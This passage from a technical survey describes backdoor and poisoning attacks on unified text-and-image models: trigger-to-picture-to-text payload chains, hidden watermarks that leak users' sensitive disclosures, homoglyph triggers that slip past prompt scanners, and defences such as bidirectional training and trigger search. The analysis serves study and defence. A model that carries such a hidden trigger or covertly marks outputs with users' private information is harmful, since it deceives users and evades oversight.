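| Weight poisoning | Rainbow flag | 58.2 / 93.4 / 57.8 | 41.3 / 88.2 / 35.0 |
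| Weight poisoning | Smoking | 68.4 / 78.2 / 65.1 | 45.3 / 69.6 / 39.4 |
| Weight poisoning | McDonald's logo | 45.8 / 82.6 / 43.3 | 48.9 / 78.3 / 41.1 |

The base rates were 0% in every case, so the success rates measure the backdoor's effect. Data poisoning achieved an average joint success of 63.1% on Janus-Pro and 44.6% on Liquid. Weight poisoning averaged 38.5% on Janus-Pro and 55.4% on Liquid. Success varied widely by target. On Janus-Pro, data poisoning worked for nine in ten prompts when the target was the rainbow flag and one in five when it was the Pear logo.

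The averages are also a poor way to compare data poisoning with weight poisoning, because the rainbow flag was the only target tested with both. For the flag, weight poisoning did somewhat better on Liquid (57.8% against 48.4%) and much worse on Janus-Pro (35.0% against 90.3%). An attacker who controls the training can also train on poisoned data and publish the result, so the lower rate on Janus-Pro reflects this particular teacher-based method, not an advantage of having less control.

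Most failures occurred during image generation. When the target appeared in the picture, the payload text followed in 82% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the model and target.

The text also changed in many cases where the classifier did not find the target in the picture. The researchers suggest that a faint or partial version of the target can set off the text. Alternatively, the models may sometimes write the payload text after ordinary pictures. The published rate for untriggered prompts is 0%, but it isn't clear whether this figure covers text that appears without the target picture.

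### Number of poisoned examples

For one target, the anarchy symbol on Liquid, the researchers varied the share of poisoned data and the length of training. Each training step used one example, so multiplying the share by the number of steps gives roughly the number of poisoned examples used in training, counting repeats. The table is sorted by that number.

| Share poisoned | Training steps | Poisoned examples seen | Joint success | Target without trigger |
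|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 | 37.2% | 0% |
| 1% | 20,000 | 200 | 44.5% | 0% |
| 1% | 50,000 | 500 | 57.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 500 | 61.9% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 500 | 49.2% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 72.3% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 86.4% | 5.7% |

How often the trigger changes both picture and text depends mainly on how many poisoned examples the model sees, counting repeats. Three quite different shares of poisoned data gave fairly similar results when that total was 500. Carlini and Terzis saw a similar pattern in image-text models, as did Souly and colleagues in language models, although those studies counted only distinct poisoned examples.

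The share of poisoned data still matters for hiding the attack. At 5% or 10%, the target began to appear without the trigger, which a user might notice. An attacker who wants to stay hidden does better with few poisoned examples and long training, but an outsider can't control how long the developer trains.

The trigger doesn't need to be related to the target. When the researchers used weight poisoning to make Liquid draw smoking, a word for an unrelated household object had a joint success rate of 66.2%, compared with 66.8% for a word closely related to smoking. A related word is mainly useful because it looks less out of place in a prompt.

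### Human ratings and clean performance

People also rated the pictures, but only those from a simpler version of the attack that changes the picture and not the text. They saw triggered and untriggered pictures in random order and were asked whether the target was visible. They could answer "yes", "key features match", "unsure" or "no", and only "yes" counted as a success.

The human and automatic success rates were strongly correlated (0.876). Without the anarchy symbol and the McDonald's logo, whose small details people judged more strictly, the averages were almost the same, at 55.0% for people and 55.1% for the classifier. They were this close only because people counted more successes than the classifier on Liquid (67.2% against 60.7%) and fewer on Janus-Pro (42.8% against 49.5%).

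One person rated each set of 2,000 pictures, so a strict or lenient rater could have shifted the result for that entire set. The ratings support the conclusion that the attack works, but they don't establish its exact success rate or confirm the joint rates for picture and text.

Clean performance is harder to judge for a unified model, because damage can affect drawing, understanding or both. The researchers used two measures, FID and POPE. FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures, and a lower score means they are more alike. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains, so random guessing gives about 50%.

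For the full attack on picture and text, FID generally stayed close to that of a comparably trained clean model. The largest increase, from 9.72 to 11.48, was on Liquid with data poisoning. POPE scores changed more. With weight poisoning, Liquid's score fell from 79.26 to between 74.38 and 75.59, and Janus-Pro's fell from 87.52 to between 85.10 and 86.42. A user who compared Liquid's score with the published one might notice the drop.

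The attack that changes only pictures damaged Liquid's understanding more than Janus-Pro's. Liquid's POPE score fell as low as 69.83 under weight poisoning, while Janus-Pro's hardly changed. In *The Poisoned Conversation* (2026), Braun, Grebe and colleagues suggest that this is because Liquid uses one shared decoder for pictures and text, while Janus-Pro encodes pictures separately for understanding and generation. Training that changes how Janus-Pro draws may therefore do less harm to its ability to read pictures.

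This is plausible, but the two models also differ in their original training and in other parts of their design. A convincing test would compare two versions of one model that differ only in whether the paths are separate. The explanation also covers only clean performance. It does not explain the success rates, since Janus-Pro was the easiest model to attack with data poisoning and the flag, but the harder of the two to attack with weight poisoning. Separate paths did not stop the attack from passing from picture to text.

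### Why the picture has to carry the signal

An attacker could instead train the model directly to write the payload text whenever the prompt contains the trigger. The researchers tested this on the rainbow flag by keeping the training that changes the picture and replacing the link from picture to text with one from trigger to text. In another version, they linked the text to arbitrary pictures instead of the target picture.

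The table gives joint success. The figures in brackets are rates for prompts without the trigger, where these were above zero.

| Link to the payload text | Liquid, data | Janus-Pro, data | Liquid, weights | Janus-Pro, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the trigger | 14.77% | 22.73% | 9.82% | 5.40% |
| From arbitrary pictures | 36.20% (11.0%) | 58.80% (13.3%) | 10.20% (4.0%) | 42.10% (20.9%) |
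| From the target picture | 48.40% | 90.30% | 57.80% | 35.00% |

The direct link does poorly because training differs from use. In training, the payload text comes straight after the prompt. In use, the model first generates a picture, which the researchers estimate takes 1,024 steps, and then writes the text. The trigger is still in the context, but a long run of image tokens now separates it from the text, which never happened in training. The target picture is a much better signal because it comes immediately before the text in both cases.

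Linking the text to arbitrary pictures solves the distance problem but makes the attack less selective. On Janus-Pro with weight poisoning, this version succeeded 42.1% of the time, against 35.0% for the full attack. But the payload also appeared for 20.9% of prompts without the trigger, so the trigger added only about 21 percentage points, compared with 35 for the full attack.

### Pictures as triggers

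The second half of the chain can also work without the trigger word. A model that has learned to write the payload text after drawing the anarchy symbol may also write it when a user uploads a picture of the symbol. The researchers showed a poisoned Janus-Pro 300 pictures containing the symbol, some from the web and some from another image generator, without any trigger word. It wrote the payload text 84% of the time.

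The model had therefore learned to recognise the symbol in pictures outside its training data. This gives an attacker another way to activate the backdoor, but also makes accidental activation more likely, because a user might upload a picture containing the symbol for an innocent reason.

The researchers also argue that a picture can lead to the payload text, and that the link in that text can then act as a trigger for another altered picture. They tested only the step from picture to text, so the full chain remains unproven.

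### Weaker results on Emu3 and Anole

The researchers also tried Emu3, another model that generates pictures token by token. The public version needs separate fine-tuning for drawing and for understanding, so they did not consider it fully unified and tested only the attack on pictures. Data poisoning succeeded 17.4% of the time for the rainbow flag and 13.2% for the anarchy symbol. Weight poisoning succeeded between 3.8% and 52.8% of the time. Emu3's POPE score was no better than guessing, at about 50%, even before the attack, so readers cannot use it to judge whether the attack damaged the model's understanding.

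The full attack usually failed on Anole, a unified model that can mix text and pictures in one answer. With data poisoning, joint success was 15.4% for the flag and 0.8% for the anarchy symbol. Anole was bad at drawing these targets even without a backdoor. The clean model drew the flag for 18.2% of prompts that asked for it, and the backdoored model drew it for 16.4% of triggered prompts. Anole's ordinary ability limited the backdoor, as with the code models that rarely repaired a function correctly.

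Weight poisoning on Anole failed for a different reason. For the flag, the picture changed 16.2% of the time and the text 16.4%. If the two changes were unrelated, both would occur in about 2.7% of cases (0.162 × 0.164). The actual rate was 2.8%, so the altered picture had practically no influence on the text. With smoking as the target, the poisoned model drew smoking for 18.7% of triggered prompts but also 9.8% of untriggered ones. The strong results on Liquid and Janus-Pro may therefore not apply to every unified model.

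### Training on pairs in both directions

The chain depends on a picture that appears in two kinds of poisoned pair, and a developer can exploit this to defend against the attack. Developers often use different data to train a unified model to draw from descriptions and to describe pictures. The proposed defence uses the same pairs for both tasks, choosing between the tasks at random with equal probability.

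The Pear example has two poisoned pairs. One teaches the model to draw the bottle with the logo when given the text "a smart water bottle on a desk". The other teaches it to write the advertisement after seeing that picture. If the developer reverses the first pair, the model also has to learn to write "a smart water bottle on a desk" after seeing the picture. Learning two different texts for the same picture weakens the link to the advertisement.

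The researchers tested the defence against data poisoning on Liquid:

| Target | Joint success without defence | Joint success with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow flag | 48.4% | 0% |
| Anarchy symbol | 57.2% | 2.4% |
| Pear logo | 28.3% | 7.8% |

POPE scores stayed about the same, and FID rose slightly, to between 12.06 and 12.38. The drop in joint success is much larger than an even split between two texts would produce, and the researchers don't fully explain it. They don't report how often the picture changed with the defence in place. They acknowledge that the defence does not remove backdoors that affect only one kind of output, so the model might stop advertising Pear but still draw its logo.

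The defence requires the developer to control training. In weight poisoning, the attacker controls it and leaves out the reversed pairs. A user who downloads the finished checkpoint could train on their own pairs in both directions, but those pairs don't contain the attacker's picture, so they don't directly conflict with the payload text.

### Checking prompts for triggers

A service that runs one of these models could instead scan users' prompts for triggers. The researchers tried four existing scanners on trigger words and on a less natural trigger, a Greek letter that replaces an identical-looking Latin one. Across the tests that changed only pictures, the Greek letter succeeded slightly more often (57.8%) than the words (52.5%).

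The two scanners that look for attempts to override a model's instructions flagged almost nothing. A scanner for invisible characters also failed, because the Greek letter is visible. A detector for nonsense text flagged 70% of the prompts with the Greek letter, but only 4% to 6% of those with a trigger word. It flagged none of the clean prompts.

These scanners were mostly built to find other things. A service could probably remove the Greek letter more reliably by converting look-alike characters to a standard alphabet before passing the prompt to the model. That would not help when the trigger is an ordinary word like "smart", which a scanner has no basis for flagging unless the trigger is already known.

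### No test of later fine-tuning

None of the ToBAC experiments fine-tuned a poisoned model again on clean data. In the data-poisoning tests, the poisoned examples were part of the last round of training. In the weight-poisoning tests, the researchers measured the backdoor immediately after planting it. The results show that an attacker can plant this kind of backdoor, but not that it would remain after users adapt the model.

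The researchers planted the backdoors with LoRA adapters, which on Liquid made up only 1.15% of the model's weights. They expect poisoning during full fine-tuning or pre-training to plant backdoors at least as well, because more of the weights can adapt to the trigger. This is little evidence of how long those backdoors would last.

Later fine-tuning could weaken this attack more than a simple one, because joint success needs both links in the chain. A user who trains the model only to draw, or only to describe pictures, could prevent joint success by weakening one link. If clean fine-tuning left each link working in 70% of the cases where it had worked before, and the losses were independent, joint success would fall to about half its original level. Even if one link failed, the other could still change the picture or react to an uploaded one.

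### When triggers in text and pictures compete

ToBAC uses one trigger and lets its effect pass from one kind of output to another. An attacker could also put two triggers in the input, one in the text and one in a picture, and expect them to reinforce each other. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, found that the text trigger did nearly all the work. (A "modality" is a kind of data, such as text or pictures.)

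They tested InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a picture according to a written instruction, with three pairs of triggers. One training method used a mix of poisoned examples, some with only the text trigger, some with only the picture trigger and some with both. The other put both triggers in every poisoned example. The target was always the same picture of a cat.

To measure how much each trigger contributed, Wang and colleagues scored each output by how much closer it was to the cat than to the correct picture, according to CLIP. Let *v*(0) be the score without triggers, *v*(I) the score with only the picture trigger, *v*(T) with only the text trigger and *v*(IT) with both. The picture trigger's contribution is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds to the text trigger:

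½[*v*(I) − *v*(0)] + ½[*v*(IT) − *v*(T)].

The text trigger's contribution has the same form with the two triggers exchanged. A separate measure shows whether the triggers achieve more together than the sum of their individual effects:

*v*(IT) − *v*(I) − *v*(T) + *v*(0).

Suppose the four scores, in the order above, are −0.5, −0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The picture trigger raises the score by 0.1 on its own but doesn't change it when the text trigger is present, so its average contribution is 0.05. The text trigger contributes 0.95 on average. The interaction is −0.1 because the picture trigger's small effect is redundant once the text trigger is present.

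The real results were similar. Across 18 settings, the text trigger contributed between 0.74 and 1.00, and the picture trigger between 0.004 and 0.14. The interaction was negative in every setting.

In models trained with only one type of trigger, picture triggers succeeded 60.9% to 77.6% of the time and text triggers 99.6%. Picture triggers lost most of their effect only when the model could also learn a text trigger. This is unsurprising when every poisoned example contains both, since the model can lower its loss by learning the easier one. More surprisingly, the same thing happened when a third of the poisoned examples contained only the picture trigger.

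Wang and colleagues suggest that text gives the model a stronger and more consistent training signal, and that small details of a picture are lost when the model combines it with text, but they did not test these explanations. The clean task may also have favoured text. For ordinary examples, the model only had to reproduce the input picture, so it could mostly ignore the caption. That would leave the caption available as a signal for the backdoor. The balance between picture and text might be different in an editing task where the instruction matters.

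Text triggers were also the most reliable in the tests on LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL described earlier. A high success rate with both triggers present doesn't show that a backdoor needs both, because the text trigger alone may be activating it. Evaluators also need to test each trigger separately.

ToBAC's results don't contradict this. In the image editor, both triggers are in the input and compete as predictors of the same output. In ToBAC, the model generates the picture after the trigger and before the payload text, and the trigger's direct effect on that text is weaker than its effect through the picture. A text trigger may be easy to learn and still lose much of its influence after the model has generated the many tokens that make up a picture.

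### What was new in 2026

*Token by Token, Compromised* claims to describe the first backdoor attack on unified autoregressive models, which generate both text and pictures token by token. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the 2023 poster, in which Yuan and colleagues had already planted backdoors in OFA, a model that also generates its output one token at a time. The 2026 paper cites BadToken, a later attack with Yuan as lead author, but not the poster.

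The OFA experiments changed only labels, and no trigger in one kind of data affected another kind of output. This difference in what the attacks do matters more than the difference in architecture. OFA has a separate encoder for its input, while Liquid handles everything in one continuous sequence, but defending the claim on that basis would make priority depend on a fairly narrow definition of a unified model.

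Attacks on models that take in both text and pictures also predate May 2026. *VL-Trojan* (2024) poisoned the data used to teach OpenFlamingo, which generates text token by token, to follow instructions about pictures. The trigger could be in the picture or the instruction, but OpenFlamingo writes only text, so the attack could not change a picture.

ToBAC appears to be the first published attack in which one trigger changes a generated picture and, through that picture, the text that follows. The same group has since used the link between text and pictures in the other direction, to make a picture reveal something from an earlier conversation.

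## October 2026: pictures that reveal an earlier conversation

In October 2026, Braun and colleagues described an attack that leaks information about a user's conversation with a unified model, even if the model runs on the user's own computer. Suppose a user tells a poisoned model that she is pregnant, talks about other things for a while and then, in the same chat, asks for a picture of a bicycle. The model draws a normal-looking bicycle but adds an invisible mark. If she posts the picture online, the attacker can read the mark and infer that she had probably mentioned a pregnancy.

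Running the model locally doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to see the chat or connect to the computer. The altered weights add the mark, and the user reveals the information by sharing the picture. The attacker could collect pictures from the web and check them for the mark much later.

The trigger is the disclosure, which users make themselves when they talk about their lives. The model then adds the mark, which is the payload. The attacker poisons the model's weights, and could be either the company that provides the model or someone who alters an open model and uploads the result. The mark shows only whether a particular subject came up and does not contain the user's words.

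### Earlier attacks on privacy

Earlier privacy backdoors leaked a user's fine-tuning data. The attack by Wen and colleagues helps an attacker find out whether that data included a particular record. The attacker alters a checkpoint so that its loss on chosen records is unusually high or low. Fine-tuning then leaves a clear gap in loss between the records in the user's data and the others, which the attacker can detect by querying the fine-tuned model.

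They measured how often the attacker correctly identified records that were in the data (the true-positive rate) and how often the attacker mistook other records for ones in the data (the false-positive rate). In one test on personal records and a small language model, poisoning raised the true-positive rate from 4.9% to 87.4%, with the false-positive rate held at 1%.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, recovered whole training examples. They set the weights so that, ideally, only one example activates a given unit of the network. If *x* is the list of numbers that represents this example, a training step changes the unit's weights by *cx* and a constant in the unit by *c*, for some number *c*. Dividing the first change by the second gives *x*. For instance, if the weights change by (6, 10) and the constant by 2, the example was (3, 5). The same step usually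 switches the unit off, so later examples don't overwrite the stored one. Feng and Tramèr reconstructed dozens of examples this way, but their most powerful attack requires access to the fine-tuned weights.

In both attacks, the private data enters the model through fine-tuning. Braun's attack doesn't require the user to fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning might even remove the backdoor. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that also targets fine-tuning data but is hidden in the program code that comes with some models, so inspecting only the weights would miss it.

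The closest predecessor to Braun's attack is a language model that takes a secret from its prompt and hides it in the text it writes. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose odd-numbered tokens to represent 1 and even-numbered tokens to represent 0. In the best case, they recovered a four-letter secret without error 87.4% of the time. But text has less room than pictures for changes that nobody notices. Limiting the choice of tokens left odd spellings and capital letters, and when three people compared altered and ordinary texts from one model, their majority vote picked out the altered text in 91% of pairs.

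### Whether clean models already leak

Earlier conversation might also affect the pictures an unmodified model generates. To test this, Braun and colleagues used the same picture requests to generate 500 pictures after sensitive chats and 500 after neutral ones for each of five topics. They converted the pictures into CLIP vectors and trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart.

With clean BAGEL, the classifier did little better than guessing. Clean OmniGen2 leaked more, especially about pregnancy, which sometimes visibly changed the picture. The researchers left out two other unified models, Show-o2 and Emu3.5, because subjects from earlier in the chat often appeared openly in their pictures, which would make it hard to leak information secretly.

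The test might have missed subtler traces, since CLIP vectors mostly describe what a picture shows. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary text from unmodified language models carries some information about secrets in their prompts, even when the models refuse to reveal them. Unmodified image generators may also leak a little, but Braun's results suggest that an attacker would need to alter the model to get a reliable hidden signal.

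### Learning an invisible mark

The attack has two stages. The first creates the mark and a program that can read it. Both models represent a picture as a latent, a compressed grid of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels. If *z* is the latent and *m* is a message of 48 bits, a small network turns *m* into a slight change δ, and the decoder produces the marked picture from

*z* + δ.

To read the message, the attacker converts the picture back into a latent and runs it through another small network, the extractor. The two networks train together to lower

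error in reading *m* + λ‖*x*_marked − *x*_plain‖²,

where *x*_marked and *x*_plain are the pictures with and without the mark. The first term keeps the message readable and the second keeps the mark hard to see. Without the first, the extractor got 50.17% of the bits right, which is no better than guessing. Without the second, it got 99.86% right, as it did with both terms, but the average squared change in the pixels was about 28 times as large.

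Each sensitive subject has its own fixed message. The extractor compares the bits it reads with that message, and the attacker counts a close enough match as a detection.

### Adding the mark only after a disclosure

In the second stage, the attacker trains a LoRA adapter to add the mark when the user has made the disclosure. The training chats come in pairs with the same picture request and differ only in whether the earlier messages contain the disclosure.

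Both models generate pictures from noise, unlike the token-by-token models in *Token by Token, Compromised*, the group's earlier attack on pictures and text. During training, the model sees a mixture of a picture's latent *z* and random noise *n*, and learns to predict *n* − *z*. Let *P*(*c*) be its prediction after an ordinary chat, *P*(*c′*) its prediction after the same chat with the disclosure, and *P*₀ the prediction of a frozen clean copy. The attacker combines four losses:

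- The marking loss, ‖*P*(*c′*) − (*n* − *z* − δ)‖², teaches the model to produce the marked latent after a disclosure.
- The preservation loss, ‖*P*(*c*) − *P*₀(*c*)‖², keeps pictures after ordinary chats close to those from the clean model.
- The contrast loss falls as the message becomes easier to read after a disclosure than after an ordinary chat.
- The difference loss, ‖(*ẑ′* − *ẑ*) − δ‖², compares the latents that the model predicts for the two chats. It keeps the rest of the picture the same, so that the mark is the only difference.

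The researchers removed one loss at a time and averaged the results over both models and three disclosures. In the table, the detection score is the chance that a randomly chosen picture made after a disclosure matches the message better than one made without a disclosure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the CLIP similarity between pictures made with and without the disclosure.

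| Loss removed | Detection score | Matching bits without disclosure | FID | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.985 | 31.7% | 73.66 | 0.878 |
| Marking | 0.925 | 31.6% | 74.70 | 0.861 |
| Preservation | 0.939 | 36.3% | 177.94 | 0.876 |
| Contrast | 0.957 | 51.5% | 76.13 | 0.862 |
| Difference | 0.979 | 30.7% | 77.36 | 0.706 |

The preservation loss matters most for hiding the attack, because removing it badly damages ordinary pictures. Without the difference loss, the disclosure changes what the picture shows. The contrast loss matters mainly on BAGEL, where removing it raised the share of matching bits in ordinary pictures from 25.4% to 65.3%. This means the model had begun to add the message without any disclosure. OmniGen2 could learn the mark even without the marking loss, because the contrast loss also rewards a readable message.

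### Results by model and length of conversation

Braun and colleagues tested 13 disclosures about health, religion, politics, money and other personal matters. They tested each one with wordings that had not appeared in training, including indirect ones such as a remark about a due date. Each setting had 500 chats with the disclosure and 500 without it.

The true-positive rate is the share of pictures made after a disclosure that the attacker correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of pictures made without a disclosure that the attacker wrongly flags. The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, calculated from the published figures and averaged over all 13 disclosures. The columns show the number of exchanges about other subjects between the disclosure and the picture request. "Familiar" requests are captions from the photo collection used in training,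 and "unfamiliar" ones come from another collection.

| Model and requests | 0 exchanges | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGen2, familiar | 61.1% | 51.9% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| OmniGen2, unfamiliar | 65.4% | 55.5% | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| BAGEL, familiar | 78.0% | 93.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| BAGEL, unfamiliar | 48.2% | 71.9% | 71.8% | 69.3% |

A few exchanges about something else between the disclosure and the picture request did not protect the user. Oddly, BAGEL was least reliable when the request came straight after the disclosure, as it always did in training. But three exchanges is a short conversation, and the test chats contained the disclosure in two separate messages, so the results don't show what would happen if someone mentioned a diagnosis once, fifty messages earlier.

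Unfamiliar requests made detection much harder on BAGEL but not on OmniGen2. The averages also combine very different detection rates for different disclosures. On OmniGen2, the attacker detected depression 100% of the time with familiar requests at every distance, while the ten disclosures that the paper doesn't report individually averaged 41.7% to 60.0%. Allowing 5% false positives raised that average to about 90%, so many of the weaker marks were present but not clear enough for the stricter test.

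Pregnancy on OmniGen2 was weak in a different way. Its rate was 58.6% with one exchange in between and about 80% at the other distances, where allowing more false positives hardly helped. This would fit one of the five test wordings failing almost completely, though the paper doesn't give results for each wording. Pregnancy also caused the largest increase in FID, 3.11 points. Braun and colleagues think this is because clean OmniGen2 already visibly changes pictures after a mention of pregnancy, and the attack has to suppress that change.

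Training on several wordings was essential for BAGEL. Across ten disclosures, it raised the average true-positive rate on reworded disclosures from 53.0% to 88.6%, at a 5% false-positive rate. OmniGen2's average rose only from 85.5% to 91.8%, and three disclosures became harder to detect.

One adapter can also detect several subjects. With three disclosures in one OmniGen2 adapter, the correct message was the best match in all 1,500 test pictures. BAGEL separated its three messages less clearly.

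Websites often compress or resize pictures, so the researchers tried seven common changes, including strong JPEG compression. With 5% false positives allowed, the average true-positive rate barely fell, from 95.6% to 95.3% on OmniGen2 and from 97.5% to 96.7% on BAGEL. Compression had a larger effect at the stricter threshold. It lowered the average rate from about 95% to 85% for four disclosures on BAGEL, and the rate for a political disclosure on OmniGen2 from 100% to 67%.

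### What the rates mean for an attacker

Across both models, both sets of requests, all distances and all 13 disclosures, the average true-positive rate was 70.0% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose an attacker checks 1,000 marked pictures and 100,000 unmarked ones:

- 70.0% of 1,000 gives 700 correct detections;
- 1% of 100,000 gives 1,000 false detections.

Only 700 of the 1,700 flagged pictures, or 41%, would come from chats with the disclosure, so an attacker looking for people with a particular illness would be wrong more often than right. The attack could still do harm, because false detections could hurt people too, and several pictures from one person would give better evidence. If the attacker had two pictures from each user and required both to match, the same rates would give 490 correct detections and 10 false ones. This assumes the errors are independent, which they may not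 be.

The published rates also assume that the attacker already knows which pictures came from the poisoned model. In the three-disclosure comparison above, BAGEL's pictures matched an average of 55.0% of the message's bits after a disclosure and 25.4% otherwise. An unrelated photograph would probably match about half the bits by chance, so a threshold that separates these two groups could also flag many unrelated photographs. Searching the whole web might therefore produce a false-positive rate far above 1%. The problem should be smaller on OmniGen2, where the average match after a disclosure was 71.5%.

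An attacker also has to choose a threshold without knowing how long ago the disclosure was. Braun and colleagues tested this by using 250 unmarked pictures to set one threshold for each adapter, then keeping it fixed at every distance. The false-positive rate averaged 0.84% but reached 4.00% in the worst case, which would mean 4,000 false detections in the example above.

### Whether the mark would survive fine-tuning

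The paper, including its appendices, does not test whether the mark survives after a user fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean data. Similar methods have given conflicting results. In *TrojanStego*, fine-tuning on about 1,500 ordinary examples reduced the share of correct bits from 96% to 65%, and 7,000 examples reduced it to chance.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) had much more success in *SleeperMark* with a protective watermark, which lets a company prove that someone has copied its image generator. Their method also creates a hidden mark in the latent and then trains the model to add it only after a trigger. After 2,000 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on cartoon-style pictures, they still detected the mark in at least 98.0% of triggered pictures, with a false-positive rate of one in a million. After 1,000 steps of a method that updates all the weights of the image-generating network, they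 detected it in 93.4%.

A trigger alone doesn't ensure that a watermark survives fine-tuning. *SleeperMark* also tested an older watermark that appears only after a trigger, and 2,000 steps of the same LoRA fine-tuning removed it. *Robustness of Watermarking on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) likewise found watermarks vulnerable to attacks based on fine-tuning.

Braun's method resembles *SleeperMark*, which gives some reason to expect the backdoor to persist through fine-tuning. But *SleeperMark* uses a string of characters that a user's data would hardly ever contain. Real chats used to fine-tune a unified model might include ordinary disclosures followed by unmarked pictures, which would directly train the model not to add the mark. Fine-tuning only on captions and pictures would provide no such examples.

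### Detecting the mark or avoiding it

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the attack. The adapters change only the parts of the models that generate pictures, so every poisoned model had exactly the same POPE score as the clean one. FID usually changed little and sometimes improved.

The researchers also trained two kinds of classifier to detect marked pictures from general statistical features, such as noise patterns, without the attacker's extractor. On three disclosures for each model, the detection scores ranged from 0.461 to 0.786, where 0.5 is chance. Some marks therefore leave detectable traces, but not enough for a reliable check. The researchers trained the classifiers on labelled examples of marked pictures, which a user who doesn't know the trigger would struggle to obtain.

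Scanning the chat did not work either. Three of the four scanners flagged no conversations. The fourth, a detector for nonsense text, flagged 46.1% of the chats with disclosures, but mostly because the researchers had joined the disclosure to the next sentence without punctuation. When they wrote it as a proper sentence, the rate fell to 19.0%, close to the 18.5% for ordinary chats.

Braun and colleagues advise users to keep sensitive conversations separate from picture requests. Starting a new chat removes the disclosure from the model's context, so it can't trigger the backdoor. This takes almost no effort and works even if the user doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. It would not help if the application copied notes from earlier chats into the new one, or if the picture request itself contained the disclosure.

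## Checking and repairing a downloaded model

Starting a new chat protects users from one kind of backdoor, but most would rather know whether their model has any backdoor. Someone who downloads a checkpoint usually can't search its training data for poisoned examples. They can still check where the file came from, search the model for a trigger, repeat the search after fine-tuning and inspect the finished model's outputs.

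### Where the file came from

A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the checksum, so users can check a download by comparing its checksum with the one the developer published. An attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the checksum, but a digital signature makes this attack much harder. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file.

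Neither method shows that the releaser was honest. In weight poisoning, the attacker is often the publisher and can sign a backdoored checkpoint as easily as a clean one. Signatures mainly help when someone passes off an altered copy as a well-known developer's model.

Checksums are less useful for fine-tuned models. Full fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new file no longer matches the original developer's checksum. With a LoRA adapter, the user can download the base model from its developer and verify it separately. That leaves only the adapter in doubt, and Braun and colleagues used adapters to plant their backdoors in unified models.

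Reports of "malicious models" on sharing platforms can refer to two problems. Some model files contain code that runs as soon as someone loads them and might, for example, steal passwords. Other models have a backdoor in their weights, which scanners that look for such code do not detect. The number of infected files on a platform therefore does not indicate how many of its models have backdoors.

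*Patronus* cites PoisonGPT as an example of an attack through published weights. The company Mithril Security hid an altered language model on Hugging Face to show how it could spread fake news. The company announced this itself, so the case shows that someone can publish such a model but is not evidence of a criminal attack on real users.

### Searching an image encoder for a trigger

A program can look for a backdoor by searching for an input that activates it. Older scanners search for a small patch that makes a classifier give every picture the same label. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) showed why this is not enough for a downloaded encoder. They built three classifiers on one backdoored encoder, whose target was a picture of the digit one. Two scanners flagged the classifier for house numbers, which had a label for that digit, but missed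 the backdoor in the classifiers for traffic signs and everyday objects.

Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, examines the encoder directly and needs no labels. It works because a backdoored encoder gives almost the same vector to every picture with the trigger. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the vectors of 1,024 random pictures in one test.

| | Without trigger | With trigger |
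|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored encoder | 0.24 | 0.99 |

DECREE doesn't know the trigger, so it starts with a random pattern *t* and adjusts it to

minimise size(*t*), while keeping the average similarity between *h*(*x*ᵢ with *t*) and *h*(*x*ⱼ with *t*) above a threshold.

Here, *h* is the encoder under test, *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are ordinary pictures, and size means how much of each picture the pattern replaces. A pattern that covers nearly everything will produce similar vectors in any encoder, because it makes the pictures almost the same. In a backdoored encoder, a small patch is enough, so DECREE flags an encoder if the smallest pattern it can find is suspiciously small.

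Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, some of them based on CLIP, and report consistently high accuracy. The user needs the encoder's weights and some unlabelled pictures, which do not have to come from the original training data. The method assumes a fixed trigger that works on pictures of any class except the target. It also favours small patches, so it might miss faint noise spread over the whole picture, such as BadVision's trigger.

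### Backdoors that become active after fine-tuning

A scan before fine-tuning can also miss a backdoor that is not yet active. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, planted backdoors in image encoders and then trained the encoders to suppress them before release. Fine-tuning all the weights on clean data reactivated the backdoors, raising the attack success rate by an average of 57 percentage points.

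In one test, the attacker used one collection of aerial photographs, and the user fine-tuned the encoder, a ResNet-50, on another. With the trigger present, the fine-tuned model labelled 94.1% of the pictures "parking lot". When Jin and colleagues counted only the pictures of other things that the trigger moved into that class, the rate was 87.5%. On microscope slides, where the payload was "no tumour", the two rates were 91.9% and 71.8%. The gap is wider because having only two labels raises the base rate.

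The attacker has to know roughly what the user's task will be, collect similar pictures and choose a label that the task includes. Jin and colleagues don't claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks.

Of the seven defences tested, six, including DECREE, did not reliably eliminate the attack, made the model considerably worse or failed after fine-tuning on clean data. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, could detect and repair the backdoor, but only in CLIP models. Because a defence can fail after fine-tuning, users should repeat their checks on the fine-tuned model, though passing again would not prove that it is safe.

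### Repairing an encoder after one mistake

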